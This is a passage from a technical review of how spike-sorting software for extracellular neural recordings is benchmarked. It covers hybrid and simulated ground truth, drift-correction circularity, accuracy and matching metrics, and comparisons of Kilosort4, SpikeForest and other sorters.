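Buccino and colleagues used their hybrid recordings to compare Kilosort4 with Kilosort2.5, an older version that had been their institute's standard sorter. They started from 36 recordings with Neuropixels 1.0 probes (six sessions with six probes each) and 60 with Neuropixels 2.0 (15 insertions of a four-shank probe, with each shank treated as a separate recording). They made five versions of each recording and added ten neurons to each version, which gave 4,800 true units in total, 1,800 for Neuropixels 1.0 and 3,000 for Neuropixels 2.0.

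The comparison required 960 sorter runs. The team estimated that a single workstation would have needed 870 hours for the first probe type and 846 for the second. Using many machines, they finished in 14 and 12 hours. Benchmarks of this size used to be hard to repeat, which helps explain why many laboratories chose a sorter without testing it on recordings like their own.

Kilosort4 had higher precision and recall on both probes. It also had higher accuracy, the number of correct spikes divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. The table gives Kilosort4's advantage as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

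| Score | Neuropixels 1.0 | Neuropixels 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.276 | 0.408 |
| Precision | 0.272 | 0.232 |
| Recall | 0.319 | 0.415 |

By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The p-values were all below one in ten million, but with thousands of units even a small difference produces a tiny p-value. The true units are also not fully independent, because all five versions of a recording share the same noise, drift and real neurons. Kilosort4's advantage was largest for units with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10, but it took almost twice as long to run.

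The number of added neurons that each version missed is at least as informative. The team counted a neuron as matched if some unit reached an accuracy of 0.2. A unit could meet this lenient standard with only a fifth of the neuron's spikes and no others, or with all of them plus four times as many false ones. Even so, Kilosort4 matched only 3,652 of the 4,800 neurons and Kilosort2.5 only 3,046. Kilosort4 thus missed 24% of the added neurons, although all of them fired often and the team had excluded the smallest spikes. The team scored every unit that the sorters returned, so a later quality check cannot have removed the missing ones.

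Kilosort4 scored slightly worse on a measure that needs no ground truth. The team estimated each matched unit's contamination from its refractory violations, which are spikes that fall within the refractory period of another spike. The estimate was higher for Kilosort4, though the effect size was only 0.013. An experimenter who compared the two sorters by this measure alone would have seen a negligible difference in favor of the less accurate sorter.

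There are two likely reasons. When both sorters found the same neuron, Kilosort4 tended to recover more of its spikes but also to include slightly more false ones. Kilosort4 also matched about 600 more neurons, which were probably harder to sort and gave less clean units. A sorter that finds only the easy neurons will have a better average among the units it finds. If the overall comparison counts unmatched neurons as zero, the extra matches can also explain how Kilosort4 had higher precision over all added neurons despite slightly lower precision on those that both sorters found.

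A second experiment shows the problem more clearly. The team tested whether they could save storage by compressing recordings with some loss of detail before running Kilosort4. They generated new added neurons, and without lossy compression Kilosort4 matched 3,612 of them, close to the 3,652 in the first experiment. The strongest compression reduced files to about a seventh of their original size, and the number of matches fell by almost 6%, to 3,405. The estimated contamination of the matched units hardly changed, and neither did the share of the recording in which they were active, because these averages leave out the neurons that were no longer matched. The losses were limited to Neuropixels 2.0 recordings and mostly to units with small spikes, and Kilosort4 still did better on compressed data than Kilosort2.5 did on the originals.

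The Allen Institute made Kilosort4 its standard sorter in November 2024 because of these results, which agree with the benchmark that Pachitariu and colleagues published with the sorter. The evidence supports that decision for recordings like the institute's own. It is a weaker guide to how often either sorter fails on neurons that fire rarely, in bursts or in synchrony with their neighbours, because none of the added neurons fired in these ways.

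### Shared drift models favour some sorters

Hybrid recordings with drift have a built-in circularity. The builder doesn't know how the tissue moved, so they have to move the added spikes according to an estimate. If a sorter then estimates drift with the same method, it will correct for drift better in the added spikes than in the real ones.

Let $d(t)$ be the true movement, $\hat d(t)$ the builder's estimate and $\tilde d(t)$ the sorter's estimate. The sorter shifts the recording back by $\tilde d(t)$, which leaves a position error of

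$$d(t) - \tilde d(t) \ \text{ for real neurons}, \qquad \hat d(t) - \tilde d(t) \ \text{ for added neurons}.$$

When the benchmark's builder and the sorter use the same method to estimate the tissue's motion, their estimates are nearly equal, so the added neurons are almost perfectly aligned even if both estimates are wrong. For example, suppose that the tissue moves 20 micrometres and the builder's method detects only 12. A sorter that uses the same method aligns the added neurons perfectly but leaves the real ones 8 micrometres out of place. A sorter that detects all 20 micrometres aligns the real neurons but leaves the added ones 8 micrometres out of place. The first sorter would score higher on the benchmark, although the second corrects for the real motion more accurately.

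Interpolation can cause the same problem. To move a template by less than the distance between two contacts, the builder must estimate the voltage between them, and every method of estimating it distorts the spike a little. A sorter that interpolates the same way may undo part of the distortion, which it could not do for a real neuron.

One remedy is to correct the drift once, before running any of the sorters. They then all start from the same corrected data, but the benchmark no longer tests their own drift correction, and the added neurons still look easier to sort than real ones. Benchmark builders can also start from recordings with very little drift, but this leaves out one of the main causes of error.

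The Allen Institute used DREDge to build its benchmark, and its pipeline leaves drift correction to the sorter by default. Kilosort4 and Kilosort2.5 have related built-in correction methods, so any advantage from resembling DREDge should be similar for both and mostly cancel out. That advantage might not cancel out if the institute used the same recordings to compare Kilosort4 with a sorter from a different family, especially one built around DREDge.

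### Simulators from pasted spikes to whole circuits

A simulation avoids this difficulty because the true movement is known. The source of every spike is also known, even for neurons that the sorter cannot separate. However, the designer has to supply the noise, the neighbouring neurons and their coordinated firing, all of which are already present in a hybrid recording.

The easiest approach is to add recorded spike waveforms to noise. For its test data, *A Framework for the Comparative Assessment of Neuronal Spike Sorting Algorithms* (2016) averaged the spikes of cultured neurons and placed 600 to 1,000 copies at random times in a minute of real electrode noise. Each signal contained two or three neurons, and the researchers scaled the noise to obtain signal-to-noise ratios of 2, 3 and 4. They took the noise from stretches without spikes, so it lacked the small spikes of other neurons that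 a sorter might confuse with the added ones. Using an average waveform also removes the natural variation in a neuron's spikes.

More elaborate simulators compute the spikes from the physics of the cell. They divide a model neuron into many small compartments, calculate the current that flows through the membrane of each one, and add up the effects at the electrode. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *SimSort*, give the formula

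$$\phi(r_e, t) = \frac{1}{4\pi\sigma}\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\frac{I_{n,m}(t)}{|r_e - r_{n,m}|},$$

where $\phi$ is the voltage at electrode position $r_e$, $I_{n,m}$ is the membrane current of compartment $m$ in neuron $n$, $r_{n,m}$ is that compartment's position, and $\sigma$ is the conductivity of the tissue. Each current's effect declines in proportion to distance. During a spike, however, current enters the neuron in some places and leaves it in others, so the contributions partly cancel and the spike as a whole shrinks faster. The spike's shape on each contact follows from the neuron's branches and orientation, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

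Zhang and colleagues used 206 detailed models of rat cortical neurons to generate 8,192 simulated tetrode recordings. They count more than 40,000 neurons, but these are the same 206 models reused in different positions, about 200 times each on average. Each recording has only five neurons in a 100-micrometre cube. The same cube would contain about 300 at the density Pedreira and colleagues used for the rat hippocampus. The simulated recordings therefore have far less background activity and far fewer overlapping spikes than recordings from real tissue.

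The team generated this data to train a neural network to sort spikes, which makes a new form of circularity possible. A network trained on one simulator could learn that simulator's simplifications and do well on any test made with it. Zhang and colleagues kept the neuron models from one layer of cortex out of the training data, but recordings simulated with those models still have the same physics and the same kind of noise as the training data. Their additional tests on hybrid recordings and other data from outside the simulator are therefore more convincing.

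Simulating detailed neurons takes a lot of computing time. MEArec (Buccino and Einevoll, 2020) reduces this time by calculating the membrane currents of each model neuron once and storing them. It then places the neuron at many random positions and angles around a probe and computes a spike template for each. Users can generate any number of recordings from these templates by combining them with random spike times and noise. They can also make spikes smaller and wider during bursts, add drift, and control how often spikes overlap. Because they can change one of these while keeping everything else the same, they can test what causes a sorting error more cleanly than any paired or hybrid recording allows.

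That control requires simplifications. MEArec comes with 13 neuron models, all from one layer of rat cortex, although users can add others. It draws spike times at random, not from interactions between neurons. *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* placed 20 of these neurons around a 32-contact probe and added Gaussian noise that was independent on every contact. Real noise comes partly from distant neurons that several contacts pick up at once. Independent noise makes sorting easier, because a signal that appears on all neighbouring contacts is then almost certainly a spike.

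Buccino and Einevoll compare other programs that make different compromises. NeuroCube, an older simulator for single electrodes and tetrodes, generates its noise from the activity of many distant neurons, but it repeats the cell simulations for every recording. In ViSAPy, the detailed neurons receive input from a simulated network, so their firing reflects the network's activity, and the noise comes from a model fitted to experiments. Simulating long recordings this way requires powerful computers, and it is hard to get a particular firing pattern, such as a certain amount of bursting, because users can influence it only indirectly. BioNet, a tool from the Allen Institute for large networks of detailed neurons, has similar strengths and drawbacks.

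The most fully simulated recordings come from models of whole circuits, in which thousands of detailed neurons in a block of cortex excite and inhibit one another and produce the voltage at the electrode. Silent neurons, faint neighbours and synchronous firing all arise within the model. But the neuron models are mostly based on experiments on tissue outside the body, so their spikes may differ in shape and size from those in a living animal. The designer also has to add movement, electrical interference and damage near the probe separately, or leave them out.

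Buccino and Einevoll say that how realistically simulations reproduce real recordings is still an open question. Differences between simulated and real recordings can change a benchmark's conclusion, as they did when Zhao and colleagues compared methods for locating neurons. Simulating more neurons would not have fixed this, because they would all have had the same unrealistic noise.

Large collections of ground truth therefore need to be used with care. SpikeForest, Magland and colleagues' collection, contains 650 recordings with about 35,000 true units. A paired recording usually supplies only one true unit, so nearly all of these must come from other kinds of data. An average over all units would barely reflect performance on paired recordings.

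The table compares the three kinds of ground truth.

| Kind of data | True units | Realism | Errors it can reveal | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Usually one per recording; a few dozen usable neurons in the data sets described earlier | Real spikes, noise and neighbours, though the pipette can alter the neuron's firing | Missed and false spikes, merges and splits for the known neuron, including errors during bursts and synchronous activity | Spurious units, errors in all other neurons, and effects of long-term drift in short recordings |
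| Hybrid | About ten per recording; 4,800 in the benchmark of Buccino and colleagues | Real noise and neighbours; artificial spike shapes and movement, and often artificial spike times | The same errors for each added neuron, and the share of added neurons that the sorter misses | Spurious units, errors in the real neurons, and errors from bursts or synchrony if the added spikes lack them |
| Simulated | Every neuron in the recording; more than 40,000 across the recordings of Zhang and colleagues | Depends on the simulator; the noise and the coordination between neurons are often too simple | All types, including spurious units and the full number of missed neurons | Errors caused by anything that the simulator leaves out |

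## Matching sorted units to true neurons and scoring them

Every kind of ground truth gives researchers two sets of spike times, one for the true neurons and one for the sorter's units. The units are in no particular order, and there may be many more or many fewer of them than neurons. Researchers therefore have to match units to neurons before they can score the sorter.

### Counting spikes for one neuron and one unit

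Let $t_i$ be the spike times of a true neuron and $s_j$ those of a unit. A true spike counts as matched if the unit has a spike within a tolerance $\Delta$ of it:

$$n_{\text{match}} = \#\{\, i : |t_i - s_j| \le \Delta \ \text{for some } j \,\}.$$

If the unit has two spikes within the tolerance of one true spike, only one counts as a match and the other counts as a false spike. Magland and colleagues also require $\Delta$ to be shorter than half the refractory period, so that one spike in the unit can't match two true spikes of the same neuron.

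SpikeForest sets the tolerance to 1 millisecond and reports that the exact value makes little difference. The default in SpikeInterface's *Comparison module* is 0.4 milliseconds. In the Allen Institute's hybrid benchmark, Buccino and colleagues used 0.2 milliseconds, which is six samples at 30,000 samples per second. A narrower tolerance lets fewer chance coincidences count as matches.

The spikes left over are the errors: the neuron's are missed ($n_{\text{missed}}$) and the unit's are false ($n_{\text{false}}$). Three scores follow from these counts:

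$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{match}} + n_{\text{false}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{match}} + n_{\text{missed}}},$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{match}}}{n_{\text{match}} + n_{\text{missed}} + n_{\text{false}}}.$$

Accuracy here leaves out the time steps when the neuron was silent and the unit correctly had no spike, though accuracy in the everyday sense would include them. Including them would make the score useless here. If a neuron fires in one time step out of 500, a unit with no spikes at all would be 99.8% accurate.

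The three scores are linked by

$$\frac{1}{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 1,$$

so accuracy is never higher than the lower of the other two. A unit with precision and recall of 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.82, and it takes about 0.89 on both to reach 0.8, a common pass mark.

Pachitariu and colleagues tested Kilosort4 with a different score, which they also call accuracy: one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. If these rates are the shares of false and missed spikes, the two scores nearly agree for good units but differ for poor ones. With 10% false and 10% missed spikes, their score is 0.80 and the usual one is 0.82. With 40% of each, theirs is 0.20 and the usual one is 0.43. Average accuracies from papers that use different scores are therefore not directly comparable.

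### Choosing which unit represents which neuron

The software computes the accuracy of every possible pair, which gives a grid with one row per neuron and one column per unit. At this stage, accuracy is usually called agreement. Two common methods turn the grid into a list of matches.

In a free best match, each neuron gets the unit that agrees with it most, even if another neuron has the same unit. SpikeForest and the Kilosort4 paper use this method. In a one-to-one assignment, no unit can represent two neurons. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total agreement, and *How Do Spike Collisions Affect Spike Sorting Performance?* used this algorithm. SpikeInterface offers both methods and, by default, discards one-to-one matches with an agreement below 0.5 and free matches below 0.1. The 0.1 threshold is meant to exclude matches that arise by chance.

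With free matching, a neuron's score doesn't depend on how well the sorter did on any other neuron. Free matching can also expose a merge, because several neurons will match the same unit. But it counts some spikes more than once, and a shared unit's false spikes lower the score of every neuron matched to it. One-to-one assignment uses each unit once, so it gives a better estimate of false spikes overall, but only one of the neurons in a merge gets a match. Both methods score a neuron on only one piece of a split.

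### A merge and a split in numbers

Suppose neuron A fires 1,000 times and neuron B 400 times, never at the same time. One sorter merges them into a single unit with 950 of A's spikes and 380 of B's. Another sorter splits A into two units, with 600 and 380 of its spikes, and misses the remaining 20.

| Unit | Compared with | Matched | Missed | False | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
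| Merged unit | A | 950 | 50 | 380 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Merged unit | B | 380 | 20 | 950 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Larger piece of the split | A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Smaller piece of the split | A | 380 | 620 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The merge looks excellent on recall alone, because both neurons score 0.95 even though the unit doesn't separate their spikes. Precision alone can hide the split, since the larger piece scores perfectly while missing 400 of the neuron's spikes.

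Accuracy counts both kinds of error, but the merge scores higher than the split for neuron A, 0.69 to 0.60. Many experimenters would prefer the split, because joining its two pieces would recover 980 of A's spikes with no false ones, an accuracy of 0.98. Separating the merged unit would mean sorting its spikes again. The split's accuracy of 0.60 doesn't show that it can be repaired by joining the pieces, because a spike in the wrong unit counts the same as one the sorter never detected.

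The right balance between false and missed spikes depends on the experiment. Magland and colleagues point out that false spikes can make two neurons appear to interact, or make a neuron appear to respond to a stimulus, when they do not. Missed spikes lower the apparent firing rate and can produce false correlations.

The matching method changes the merge's average score. With free matching, A scores 0.69 and B 0.28, for an average of 0.48. With one-to-one assignment, the unit is matched to A and B is left unmatched, so the average drops to 0.34 if B counts as zero. Precision can't be computed for a neuron without a unit, because there are no spikes to compute it from. A benchmark can score that neuron's precision as zero or leave the neuron out. That choice may explain Kilosort4's mixed results on precision in the Allen Institute's benchmark.

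### Labels for whole units

Average scores don't show whether a sorter merges neurons or splits them, so researchers also classify the units. SpikeInterface and *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting* (2026), which tests the steps of spike sorting separately, use the same four labels, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Well detected | Accuracy of at least 0.8 for the matched neuron |
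| Overmerged | Agreement above 0.2 with more than one neuron |
| Redundant | Agreement above 0.2 with a neuron that another unit matches better |
| False positive | Agreement below 0.2 with every neuron |

The merged unit in the example is overmerged, and the smaller piece of the split is redundant. The larger piece gets no label. It is the best match for A, but its accuracy of 0.60 is too low for it to count as well detected.

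The thresholds can hide a merge. If a unit contains every spike of two neurons, and the quieter one fires $q$ times as often as the busier one, the unit's agreement is $1/(1+q)$ with the busier neuron and $q/(1+q)$ with the quieter one. At $q = 0.25$ these are exactly 0.8 and 0.2. If the quieter neuron fires less than a quarter as often as the busier one, the unit counts as well detected and not as overmerged. The quieter neuron appears in the results only as missed.

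A "false positive" unit can also consist of real spikes. If a sorter finds 980 of a neuron's 1,000 spikes but divides them evenly among five units, each unit has an agreement of 0.196. All five are false positives by this definition, although all their spikes come from one neuron. A unit that pools the spikes of six equally active neurons is also a false positive, because its agreement with each is about 0.17. The number of false positive units is therefore an upper limit on the number of units that correspond to no neuron.

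### How scoring choices change the result

**Signal-to-noise cut-off.** Most benchmarks include neurons whose spikes are too small for any sorter to find, which lowers every sorter's average accuracy. SpikeForest averages accuracy only over neurons above a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A neuron's SNR is the peak of its average spike divided by the noise on the contact where that peak occurs. The published results use a cut-off of 8, which website users can change.

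The cut-off can decide which sorter scores higher. Suppose a recording has 100 neurons, 40 of them above the cut-off. Sorter X has an average accuracy of 0.90 on those 40 and 0.10 on the rest, while sorter Y has 0.85 and 0.50. X scores higher with the cut-off, but over all 100 neurons Y averages 0.64 and X only 0.42. An experimenter who only wants a few clean units might reasonably choose X, and one who needs as many neurons as possible should choose Y.

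Magland and colleagues also report how many neurons each sorter recovered with an accuracy above 0.8, whatever their SNR. Differences in accuracy on the same side of 0.8 don't affect this count, so 0.81 counts as much as a perfect score. SpyKING CIRCUS was among the best sorters by average accuracy in ten of SpikeForest's 13 groups of recordings, but it ranked much lower by this count.

**Averaging over neurons.** SpikeForest gives every neuron equal weight, however often it fires. Suppose an hour-long recording has one neuron that fires 54,000 times and nine that fire 360 times each. A sorter that finds the busy neuron perfectly and misses the other nine has an average accuracy of 0.10 over neurons, even though it has found 94% of the spikes. The average over neurons is the better guide for anyone who wants to know what share of the cells they are recording, because an average over spikes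 would almost entirely hide the loss of neurons that fire rarely.

But equal weighting makes the average unstable for small collections. One SpikeForest set of paired recordings has 15 neurons, but only 11 have spikes large enough for any of the sorters to find. If a sorter splits or merges one of those 11 and its accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the average falls by 0.05. Magland and colleagues warn that one such error can determine which sorter ranks first.

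**Failed runs.** Sorters sometimes crash, and SpikeForest stops any run that takes longer than an hour. Leaving these recordings out rewards a sorter that crashes on the hard ones, which Magland and colleagues saw happen, but scoring them as zero understates the sorter's accuracy when it works. They instead estimate the missing scores by linear regression. They fit a model on the recordings the sorter finished, predicting its accuracy from the accuracies of sorters that never failed, and apply that model to the recordings it did not finish.

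Suppose a sorter scores 0.90 on nine recordings and crashes on a tenth, for which the regression predicts 0.30. Its average is 0.90 if the tenth recording is left out, 0.81 if the crash is scored as zero, and 0.84 if the prediction is used. The prediction estimates how accurate the sorter would have been if it had finished, which helps a developer who can fix the crash. A laboratory that can't fix it gets no units from that recording, so zero is closer to the result it gets. SpikeForest marks averages that include predicted scores with an asterisk. It doesn't fill in missing results when it counts neurons above 0.8, so a crash affects that count in the same way as finding no units.

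**Spurious units.** Best-match scoring counts only the units that match a true neuron, so a sorter can report any number of additional units without losing points. Extra units can even raise its score. If a sorter returned ten slightly different versions of each unit, the benchmark would use the true spike times to pick the best one, which an experimenter cannot do. The scoring example in Kilosort's documentation, for a simulated recording with 600 neurons, reports 553 correct and 47 missed but gives no figure for the units that match none of them.

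Paired and hybrid recordings can't supply that figure, so researchers need fully simulated recordings. In *SpikeInterface, a unified framework for spike sorting* (2020), Buccino, Hurwitz and colleagues simulated a Neuropixels recording with 250 neurons and ran six sorters on it. Kilosort2 detected 245 of the neurons well, a nearly perfect result by best-match scoring. But it returned 415 units in all, and the other 170, about two in five of the total, were 147 false positives, 21 redundant units and two overmerged ones.

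Kilosort2 has an optional filter that removes units with an estimated contamination above 20%. Turning it on reduced the false positives to 93 and the well-detected units to 241. These counts therefore also depend on whether a benchmark scores all of a sorter's units or only those that pass the sorter's own checks.

Pachitariu and colleagues, who develop Kilosort, dispute this evidence. They found that the waveforms in such biophysical simulations differ from recorded waveforms of real neurons, and concluded that this mismatch explains the many false positives. Kilosort4 also produced many false positives in the simulations of *Opening the black box toward a modular approach to spike sorting*, especially when the recording had drifted and the researchers had corrected for it. Those simulations used a different method, but the same objection could apply because their waveforms came from a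 mathematical formula. Simulations built from recorded waveforms are better suited to settling the question. Pachitariu and colleagues built some, but their summary of the results counts only the false positive units with few refractory violations.

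## How the sorters compared and which steps failed

Until 2020, almost every comparison of spike sorters appeared in a paper that introduced a new one. Magland and colleagues point out that developers can easily, without intending to, choose simulations that suit their own method, and that readers have no practical way to check whether the developers ran the rival sorters properly. SpikeForest was the first large attempt at a neutral comparison. The team ran ten sorters on the collection's 650 recordings from eleven laboratories and published the data, the code and all the settings.

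### Ten sorters on the same recordings

Running other people's software fairly is difficult. The SpikeForest team packaged each sorter with the exact operating system and libraries it needed, used default or recommended settings for most of them, and sent preliminary results to the developers of all ten. They also tried an eleventh sorter, YASS, which performed so badly that they suspected an installation problem. They contacted its developers but could not solve the problem, so they left YASS out because its score might have reflected the installation rather than the algorithm.

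None of the ten sorters was the best overall, but four were among the most accurate in at least six of the 13 groups of recordings.

| Sorter | Groups in which it was among the most accurate | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| SpyKING CIRCUS | 10 | Ranked much lower by the number of neurons recovered with an accuracy above 0.8 |
| IronClust | 8 | Especially strong on simulated and drifting recordings; never crashed |
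| KiloSort2 | 6 | Stayed accurate for some neurons with small spikes; crashed often and returned the most false positive units in simulations |
| MountainSort4 | 6 | Especially strong on single electrodes and tetrodes |

The sorters' exact ranking matters less than it seems, especially for paired recordings, where a single split or merge can change which sorter ranks first in a small group of recordings.

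The comparison was also not entirely neutral, because members of the SpikeForest team had helped to write four of the ten sorters (IronClust, JRCLUST, MountainSort4 and Tridesclous), two of which are in the table. There is little sign that this distorted the results. SpyKING CIRCUS, which came from outside the team, was among the leaders most often, and Tridesclous did poorly on most groups. But MountainSort4 came first on a group of tetrode recordings that its developers had used to build it. That group has no ground truth, so the team scored the sorters against three people's manual sorting of the same session.

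### More false spikes in real recordings

For most sorters, precision on the paired recordings was much lower than recall. The units contained most of the neuron's spikes but also many spikes that weren't from that neuron. On simulated recordings, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues conclude that even sophisticated simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue.

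A likely reason is that real tissue contains many faint neurons whose spikes a sorter can add to a unit by mistake, while many simulators include few such neurons or replace them with random noise. Gaps in the pipette's record could also contribute, because a spike that the sorter finds and the pipette misses counts as false. The manually sorted recordings showed the same low precision without any pipette, but people also miss spikes when they draw cluster boundaries, so missed spikes could still explain some of the low precision in both kinds of recording.

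Whatever causes the difference, developers who improve their sorters using only simulations may concentrate on recovering missed spikes, although false spikes are the more common error in the real recordings.

### Tuning a sorter on public data

Developers can download all of SpikeForest's recordings with their true spike times and adjust a sorter until it scores well. The developers of SpyKING CIRCUS, HerdingSpikes2, IronClust and Tridesclous used the data to improve their software before the results came out. A sorter tuned this way may overfit to the benchmark's recordings, so that its score rises more than its accuracy on new recordings.

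Magland and colleagues expected this bias to be small. They argued that it would be hard to overfit 650 varied recordings by adjusting a few dozen settings, especially since each sorter used one set of settings for every recording. The code is also public, so others could spot a sorter with special rules for the test data. They considered a competition in which the organisers keep the true spike times secret, but then researchers could not examine the errors. They thought the benefit of better sorters far outweighed the risk, and that the field would eventually need both open and secret test data.

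The argument is convincing for numerical settings but weaker for the design of an algorithm. The 650 recordings also vary less than 650 independent recordings would. One group is 100 single-channel recordings taken from other paired recordings in the collection, and another is one session cut into different lengths. Recordings from the same simulator share its assumptions about noise and spike shape, so a developer could adapt a sorter to a simulator without overfitting any one recording. SpyKING CIRCUS improved over several months of testing on SpikeForest, but it would have to be tested on new recordings to measure how much of the improvement carries over.

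SpikeForest's designers intended to update the rankings continuously, but the published results date from March 2020 and include no version of Kilosort later than Kilosort2. *Opening the black box* (Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues, 2026) lists five of the ten sorters, including IronClust and the original SpyKING CIRCUS, as currently unmaintained. Most of SpikeForest's recordings last around ten minutes, and only three sets of simulations test drift.

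### Kilosort4 on its developers' simulations

Pachitariu and colleagues considered the existing paired recordings too easy, describing them as very short recordings from anaesthetised animals, with less drift and less neural activity than a typical experiment. This is true of most of them, although SpikeForest also has 29 paired recordings from awake mice, the longest lasting 36 minutes. The developers built their own simulations to test Kilosort4 on harder data.

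To measure how a real neuron's spike changes as the tissue moves, they searched more than 500 Neuropixels recordings and found 11 in which the tissue had drifted steadily over at least 40 micrometres, the distance after which the probe's pattern of contacts repeats. They averaged each neuron's spikes separately for every 2 micrometres of movement, which gave the spike's shape at 20 positions. They then built each 45-minute simulation from 600 such neurons, 600 fainter ones as background, and random noise.

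The simulations covered six conditions: no drift, medium drift (a range of about 9 micrometres), high drift (about 28 micrometres), 300 brief jolts of 10 micrometres each, and two in which the tissue jumped by 30 micrometres halfway through. Those two differed in whether the contacts had the standard arrangement or were aligned in straight columns.

Kilosort4 found about 80 to 90% of the 600 neurons, counting a neuron as found if its score exceeded 0.8. It found 555 with medium drift. The closest competitor from another group, IronClust, generally found about half. SpyKING CIRCUS and MountainSort4 did about as well as IronClust with no drift, medium drift or brief jolts, but much worse with larger movements. Many sorters split neurons in two when the tissue jumped. Many neurons scored exactly 0.5 because their best-matching unit had only the half of the spikes from before or after the jump.

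To make the comparison fairer, the developers tried several detection thresholds for IronClust, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS and kept the one that found the most neurons in the medium-drift simulation. Kilosort4 also came first in two tests without drift: a hybrid test with 300 neurons added to three real recordings, and a full simulation with 600 neurons.

But the true neurons in these tests came from Kilosort's own output. The developers used neurons that an earlier version of Kilosort had found, and that appeared to have little contamination, for the drift simulations, and neurons that Kilosort4 had found for the hybrid recordings. The tests therefore couldn't include any real neuron that Kilosort cannot isolate. The developers also discarded about a quarter of the drifting neurons because their shapes changed in ways that movement along the probe didn't seem to explain. They filled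 in the shapes between the 2-micrometre steps with the same type of interpolation that Kilosort uses to correct drift, but the steps are so small that this probably matters less than the choice of neurons.

The Allen Institute's hybrid benchmark suggests that 80 to 90% is optimistic for other recordings. Buccino and colleagues required an accuracy of only 0.2 to count a neuron as matched, and Kilosort4 still missed 24% of the neurons they added. Their recordings had real background activity and different spike sizes, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how Pachitariu and colleagues chose their neurons.

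Two older sorters also ranked differently in the two benchmarks. In SpikeForest, IronClust was among the leaders more often than Kilosort2 and did particularly well on drifting recordings. In the simulations of Pachitariu and colleagues, Kilosort2 beat IronClust in every drift condition. A laboratory choosing between the two for drifting recordings would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark it used. One of IronClust's developers belonged to the SpikeForest team and built much of the sorter with access to its data, which may partly explain the difference, but the benchmarks also differ in recording length, noise and scoring.

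### Why correcting drift is not enough

Both benchmarks show that drift causes errors, but a sorter's overall score doesn't reveal which part of the drift correction fails. The sorter could estimate the movement wrongly, or estimate it correctly and then damage the recording while shifting it back. Garcia, Windolf and colleagues separated these possibilities in their 2024 drift study by giving the correction step the true movement instead of an estimate.

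They simulated ten-minute recordings with 256 neurons on a 128-contact probe. They paired each drifting recording with a static one that had the same neurons, spike times and noise. For three kinds of movement, they sorted both versions with Kilosort2.5 and counted the neurons it recovered with an accuracy of at least 0.8.

| Movement | Still twin | Best available estimate of movement | Kilosort2.5's own estimate |
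|---|---|---|---|
| Slow zigzag of 30 µm, same at all depths | 165 | 118 | 110 |
| Slow zigzag of 12 to 30 µm, depending on depth | 165 | 136 | 124 |
| Sudden jumps of up to 40 µm | 165 | 107 | 79 |

Even with the better estimate of movement, the sorter lost between 18% and 35% of the neurons it had found in the matching recording without movement. It was about as accurate when given the true movement, so the remaining loss had to come from a later step. The team attributed it mainly to interpolation.

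To undo a shift, the software estimates each contact's voltage as a weighted sum of the voltages on nearby contacts,

$$\hat V(p,t) = \sum_c W_c(p)\, V_c(t),$$

where $p$ is the position at which the contact would have been relative to the tissue, $V_c(t)$ is the voltage on contact $c$, and the weights $W_c(p)$ depend on how far each contact is from $p$. The sum can blur a spike. Suppose a spike measures 100 microvolts on a contact level with the neuron and 75 microvolts at 10 micrometres above or below it. If the tissue moves so that the neuron lies midway between two contacts 20 micrometres apart, both record 75 microvolts. Their average is 75, but the original contact would have recorded 100. The corrected spike is in the right place but too small.

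Garcia, Windolf and colleagues saw this in their simulations. Spikes were larger after interpolation than in the uncorrected drifting recording, but smaller than in the matching recording without drift. Sorting also split some neurons into several pieces. When the team used the true spike times to join these pieces, accuracy recovered for most neurons with large spikes. Experimenters can't repair a real recording this way because they don't have the true spike times to show which pieces belong together.

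### Perfect input for each step

Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues extended this approach to the rest of the sorting pipeline. They tested clustering and template matching separately, giving each the correct output of the previous step. If a step fails with correct input, the problem is in that step or in the recording.

The team generated 30-minute recordings with 500 neurons on a probe modelled on Neuropixels 1.0. A formula produced each neuron's spike shape from its position, so the team knew exactly how the shape should change when the tissue moved. Firing rates ranged from 0.1 to 30 spikes a second. As in the 2024 study, every recording with drift had a matching recording without it. The team estimated the movement with DREDge, the method used in the Allen Institute's benchmark, and corrected for it by interpolation.

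| Step | Perfect input | Result in still tissue | Result after drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | None needed | Started to miss spikes of neurons with an SNR below about 20 | Not tested |
| Clustering | True spike times | At best 420 of 500 neurons found | Far fewer neurons found |
| Template matching | True templates | Accuracy rose steeply with SNR | Much lower accuracy for all methods |

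The team compared two ways of detecting spikes. Simple thresholding marks peaks that exceed five times the noise and are the largest within 50 micrometres. Matched filtering slides a set of typical spike shapes along the recording and marks where one fits, so it can use the signal from several contacts at once. It found more of the small spikes but took longer. Thresholding did slightly better on very large spikes, possibly because two large spikes that overlap no longer resemble a typical shape.

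An SNR of 20 is high, so detection alone misses some spikes even from prominent neurons. Template matching can recover missed spikes because it searches the recording again. The sorter can build a good template for a neuron even when detection misses many of its spikes.

**Clustering.** The four clustering methods came from existing sorters or were new variants, and all received the time of every true spike. In still tissue, the best method found 420 of the 500 neurons. The neurons it missed mostly had small spikes. Low firing rates caused much less trouble, although the slowest neurons fired only about 180 times in the recording. The test made these slow neurons easier to find, since the methods didn't have to detect their spikes first.

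A score for the whole sorter could not have shown which step caused this loss. If a complete sorter finds 420 of 500 neurons, any of its steps could have lost the other 80. In this test detection was perfect, so improving it could not have helped. Developers would have to improve the clustering or the features it uses, or accept that some neurons are too faint to separate in such recordings.

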